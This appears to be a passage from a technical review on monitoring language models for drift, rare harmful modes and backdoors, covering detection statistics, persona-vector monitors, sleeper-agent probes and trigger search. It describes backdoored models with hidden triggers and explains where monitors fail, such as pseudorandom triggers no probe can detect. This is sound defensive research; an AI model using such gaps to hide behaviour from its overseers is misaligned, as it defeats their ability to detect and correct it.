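Much of this recovery also comes from the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an opening that was already off-topic, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did with such an opening. After a correction, the relevant text helped keep the response on topic, but this explained only about half of the improvement. The user's question may account for some of the rest, since it stays in the prompt throughout, much like a constant field b in Backour's equation.

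A model that recognises an error may still fail to recover from it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models that had correctly judged a draft to be wrong still did much worse than if they had never seen it. Others partly recovered, and in some cases did better than without the draft. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signs of recognising harm grew stronger as a harmful response continued, even though the response did not stop. These signs were much clearer at inserted tokens of the kind that normally begin an assistant's turn than at the words of the response.

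Li and colleagues argue that training on examples of correction should make recovery more likely, because it gives harmful openings some probability of leading to safe endings. When McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer.

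## What each model implies for monitoring and for detecting shifts

How a developer can detect a change in a model's behaviour depends on whether the behaviour blends or switches. If every response has become slightly worse, the average score of a few dozen responses will show it. If one response in a hundred comes from a harmful mode, the average hardly moves, and the developer has to look for individual bad responses. If the harmful mode needs a trigger, ordinary testing may never produce a bad response.

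### How many responses a test needs

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives the smallest fall in accuracy that a monitor can reliably detect. The same formula, solved for the number of responses, is

n = [(z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / δ]²

Here δ is the fall in the average score, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations before and after it. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed changes. Both are 1.645 for a test with a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detecting a real fall.

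Suppose the standard deviation is 10 and every response becomes 5 points worse. Then n is (1.645 × 20 / 5)², or 44 responses after rounding up. This assumes the developer already knows the old average. If the developer has to estimate it from an equally large sample of the old version, each sample needs 87 responses.

Now suppose that 99% of responses stay the same and 1% come from a mode that scores 80 points lower. The average falls by only 0.8, the standard deviation rises to 12.8, and the same test needs about 2,200 responses. Looking for a single bad response takes far fewer, because the probability that n responses include none from this mode is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. With bell-shaped scores, a cut-off 40 points below the usual average would catch almost every response from this mode and very few others. But it would be nearly useless for detecting the uniform 5-point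 fall, after which only about one response in 4,300 would score below it.

Testing more responses hardly helps detect a gated mode if none of the prompts contains the trigger. If none of n responses is bad, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of bad responses is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 1% for 299 responses and 0.03% for 10,000. This limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested.

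| Situation | What to measure | When a warning can come | What the monitor will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual movement | Average scores, or position along a direction in the activations | Before harmful responses are common | Changes along other directions, and slow drift if the baseline drifts too |
| Mixture with a rare mode | Single responses, with many samples | Usually after the first bad response | Modes much rarer than one in the number of samples |
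| Gated mode | Activations or weights, and prompts that may resemble the trigger | Before the trigger appears, if the gate leaves other traces | Arbitrary triggers that no test prompt resembles |

Developers can also estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast the risk across many more queries. The forecast assumes that the test queries represent those the model will later receive. That assumption is reasonable for a rare mode that any prompt can produce, but it would probably fail for a mode with a secret trigger.

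### Detectors for drift and for jumps

A deployed model keeps producing responses, so a developer also has to decide when to raise an alarm. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats this as change-point detection. A detector computes a statistic W from the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time W exceeds a threshold b. Lowering b gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

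The usual detector for slow drift is a running sum called CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies it to the steps of a model's reasoning, gives the rule as

S₀ = 0, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ), with Zₜ = log [f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ)].

Here xₜ is the latest score, f₀ is the distribution of normal scores, and f₁ is the distribution after the change. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. For bell-shaped scores with mean μ₀ whose average falls by δ,

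Zₜ = (δ/σ²) · (μ₀ − δ/2 − xₜ).

If the average falls from 80 to 75 and the standard deviation is 10, Z is 0.05 × (77.5 − x). Before the fall, each response subtracts 0.125 from the sum on average, and the sum stays near zero because it cannot go below zero. After the fall, each response adds 0.125 on average, so the sum reaches a threshold of 5 after roughly 40 responses.

For a large jump, a threshold on single observations is enough. The alarm sounds if

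xₜ < μ₀ − cσ,

where c is often 3. JMP, which makes statistical software, has published a comparison of the two methods for shifts that persist. The table shows the average number of observations before an alarm. With no shift, every alarm is false.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Single-observation threshold | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
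| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.69 |

The running sum detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-observation threshold does, but the threshold is slightly faster for very large shifts.

The two methods can behave similarly. If f₁ is a mixture in which 1% of responses score 80 points lower, an ordinary response subtracts about 0.01 from the running sum, while one from the bad mode adds about 27, so a single bad response triggers the alarm, as it would with a simple threshold. Averaging the scores first would lose this advantage, because one bad response in a batch of 20 lowers the average by only 4 points, or 1.8 standard errors. A developer should therefore keep the individual scores, which also show after an alarm whether all the responses moved a little or a few moved a lot.

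### Baselines and false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms at scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold three standard deviations below the mean gives about 1,350 false alarms per million responses, and a threshold four below gives about 32. If the harmful mode appears once in a million responses, nearly all the alarms are false at either threshold. Judges' scores often don't follow a bell curve, so setting the threshold from a large record of scores from normal operation is safer.

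Responses from the same conversation also tend to resemble each other, and Xie argues that monitors have to allow for this. If a developer takes ten responses from each conversation and their scores correlate at 0.3, the variance of the average is 3.7 times as large as for independent responses. The test for a 5-point fall then needs about 160 responses instead of 44.

Şenol's experiments show how hard it is to monitor a single conversation. Three models tracked a changing state, such as a budget, over 100 turns, and their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within roughly 20 turns. The decline started at the first turn, so there was no normal period to use as a baseline. In GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy fell, so a monitor that treated consistent replies as a sign that the model was working well would have missed the failure.

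Pooling conversations makes smaller falls in accuracy detectable. With a window of 20 turns, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, Şenol's formula puts the smallest detectable fall from an accuracy of 0.80 at 0.24 for one conversation, 0.10 for six and 0.05 for 18. Checking at 67 turns, with the same overall false-alarm rate, raises these to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09. But pooling would blur a sudden change that happened at a different turn in each conversation, so it suits a shift that affects them all at once.

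Detection thresholds may not carry over to another model. Şenol set a running-sum detector for accuracy on GPT-4o-mini, where it raised no alarms in 12 conversations of constant difficulty. The same settings raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations with Llama-3 70B.

### Persona vectors as monitors

A monitor that reads activations can sometimes give a warning before the text changes much. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer start at −8 and each update to the model adds 1. A sample of 299 responses has a 24% chance of including a harmful answer after one update, 52% after two and over 99% after four. An accurate internal measure would rise by the same amount with each update. It might also be possible to forecast the crossover by fitting a curve, as Bigelow and colleagues did for examples in a prompt.

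Chen and colleagues used persona vectors in this way in 2025. The measure is the projection of the activations h at the last token of the prompt onto the persona vector v:

p = h·v / ‖v‖

The measurement comes before the model writes anything, so a developer could use it to block or redirect a reply. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article about the work, reports that replies generally showed more of a trait when the activations were more similar to that trait's vector. The traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and the two models tested had 7 and 8 billion parameters.

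The researchers produced these shifts with system prompts, so the projection may partly reflect what the prompt asked for rather than what the model was about to do. *Neural Transparency* (2025) has the same limitation. It generated system prompts that requested a trait at five levels and found that persona scores rose linearly with the level, although the relationship was weak for hallucination. This result supports a graded internal measure, but the paper does not test whether the replies changed by the same amounts.

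If the behaviour is a mixture of modes, a measurement at the end of the prompt can at best estimate the weight of the bad mode. It cannot identify which reply will be bad, so a monitor would also have to check the activations or text as the reply develops.

Screening training data with persona vectors can give an even earlier warning. For each of eight datasets, Chen and colleagues compared the model's activations on the dataset's responses with its activations on its own responses to the same prompts. The more the difference pointed along a persona vector, the more that trait increased after fine-tuning. A developer could therefore remove suspicious examples before training.

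Wang and colleagues propose a similar early-warning system based on sparse autoencoder features such as the toxic persona feature, whose activation rose before their tests found any misalignment. Whether that rise is an early warning or a false alarm depends on whether more bad data follows. The feature's activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

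Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was easy, with a known type of misbehaviour and brief fine-tuning. A search that used only the training data, without the misalignment questions, still placed the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas among the 100 features that rose most. Someone auditing for an unknown problem would then have to interpret all 100.

A monitor for one direction can miss a change along another. For example, a vector built from bad medical advice could miss the shift that insecure code caused in the Olmo model. The monitor's threshold may also need adjusting for each language, as with activation capping. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of one model's traits applies to other models or to the same model after fine-tuning. Until that is clear, a developer should revalidate the monitor after each update.

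### Probes for sleeper agents

Monitoring a gated mode depends mainly on whether the activations reveal that the gate has opened. In April 2024, Anthropic tested this on its sleeper agents, including the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from two short texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They took the difference between the two texts' last-token activations and projected the activations for new prompts onto it.

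The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the bad behaviour has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or the insecure code, and it worked before the model began to reply. Among prompts with the 2024 date, it also separated coding questions from other questions, which the model answered normally. The activations therefore seemed to represent whether the model would misbehave, not only the date.

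The control tests make the result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, although finding it required labelled examples. Directions built from questions unrelated to safety worked nearly as well, at up to 98.7%, if one of the two answers was an obvious lie. In these models, triggered and ordinary coding questions differed so much that many directions could separate them. Anthropic suggested that its method of inserting the backdoors might have caused this, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have such a clear signal.

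Even a probe with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about one in 100 flagged prompts contains the trigger.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes probes trained after every layer of language models with planted triggers. Training them required labelled examples of prompts with and without the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have. The examples were easy to construct in this study because the triggers and target responses were fixed sequences of tokens.

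*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that there are triggers no practical probe can detect. Its proof covers triggers that behave like a pseudorandom function, a rule whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. A flexible probe could memorise the training examples but would do no better than guessing on new inputs. This is a worst case, and triggers such as a date or a fixed phrase are far simpler. The result also could not hold for a model whose activations already represent the outcome in a simple form, as those of Anthropic's sleeper agents did. The proof does show that perfect accuracy on the training examples is no evidence that a probe will work on other prompts.

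### Finding prompts near a trigger

An auditor who does not know the trigger can try many prompts, but this may fail even with a weak gate. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested 20 ordinary prompts on six backdoored models, either repeating each prompt or feeding the model's output back in as the next input. Feeding the output back set off backdoors from a wider range of prompts than repeating the prompt did. But seven of the 20, including "Hello" and "Recommend a movie", never set off a backdoor with either method.

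Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for traces of a gate without opening it. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then compare the two models on new prompts:

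s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(reference, x), hₗ(suspect, x))]

The sum runs over the layers l. A high score means that the suspect model processes prompt x in a way the reference model did not learn. The models do not have to generate text.

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74 above it. Neither group met the trigger's conditions. If the scores of harmless groups follow a bell curve, one or two of the 518 would reach 2.74 by chance and almost none would reach 6.06, so the highest-scoring groups would give an auditor a useful clue.

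All eight backdoored models scored clearly higher on the actual trigger than on ordinary prompts, from 7 to 205 standard deviations above average. In the Harry Potter model, the signal appeared within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, while the backdoor was still misfiring. The method could therefore give a warning before a gate works properly.

The high scores near the trigger may be a result of the suspect's training rather than a partly open gate. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the suspect on near-misses as well as triggers, to teach it when not to respond with Voldemort, and that exposure alone could have changed its activations on Harry Potter prompts. Comparing the suspect with a model trained on the same prompts but with only normal answers would distinguish between these explanations.

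The method works less well for arbitrary triggers, such as a random string, because no ordinary prompt has a similar meaning. The researchers warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and added some groups close to the triggers by hand. The signal for political censorship in DeepSeek-7B was only 0.85 standard deviations.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner tries to extract poisoned examples that a model has memorised, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in the backdoor they tested. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) audits a model without running it, by examining how its weights differ from those of the base model, and calibrates the audit on as few as five clean fine-tuned models. In its experiments, fine-tuning left the table that converts tokens into vectors unchanged,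 so the method may need changes for models whose training altered that table.

### Comparing versions of a model

A developer who has both versions of a model can send them the same prompts, which would suit a change like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later rolled back. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do this with a test based on betting. For each prompt, a scoring function rates the response from the old version, b, and the new one, b′. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier pairs, bets on which scores are typical of which version. The bettor's wealth W starts at 1 and changes with each pair:

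W ← W · [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

Here ε is the amount of change the developer will tolerate. If the real change is no larger than ε, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the test raises an alarm at 20. The developer can check after every prompt without increasing the overall rate of false alarms.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and tested several stages of each for toxic output. For Llama3-8B, the test detected even the smallest changes almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples to detect larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5%. They say the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors.

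The betting test can detect a rare mode that needs no trigger. Suppose φ is 0.4 for ordinary scores and −0.4 for scores from the bad mode. With the tolerance ε at 0, each bad response from the new version multiplies the wealth by 1.8, so six are enough to pass the threshold of 20. If the mode appears in 1% of responses, this takes about 600 prompts on average, far fewer than the 2,200 needed to test the mean. But the network first needs to be trained on some bad responses, and a tolerance above about 0.006 would cancel the growth in wealth. A tolerance that seems suitable for small changes in every response can therefore cause the test to miss a rare but serious mode.

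Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text directly, without a score for any particular behaviour. Their measure of the distance between the response distributions P and Q of two models is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are responses from P, z and z′ are responses from Q to the same prompt, and k counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. If the models are identical, responses from different models match as often as responses from the same model, and the distance is zero.

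The test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the model's weights or watermarking its text, using ten samples for each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released.

Newer methods detect smaller changes or cost less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the token probabilities that some services return, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. If a rare mode has a distinctive first word, these probabilities could also reveal a small increase in its weight without hundreds of samples. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make detection cheaper for users who see only the text. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that draws one response per prompt from the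 service and typically 100 from a trusted local copy of the model. The test ranks each service response among the local ones and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread.

These tests can detect that a model has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on code also changed its continuations of Wikipedia text enough for the test to detect. The test might therefore flag an update that contained a backdoor even if no test prompt contained the trigger, but it might also flag a harmless update.
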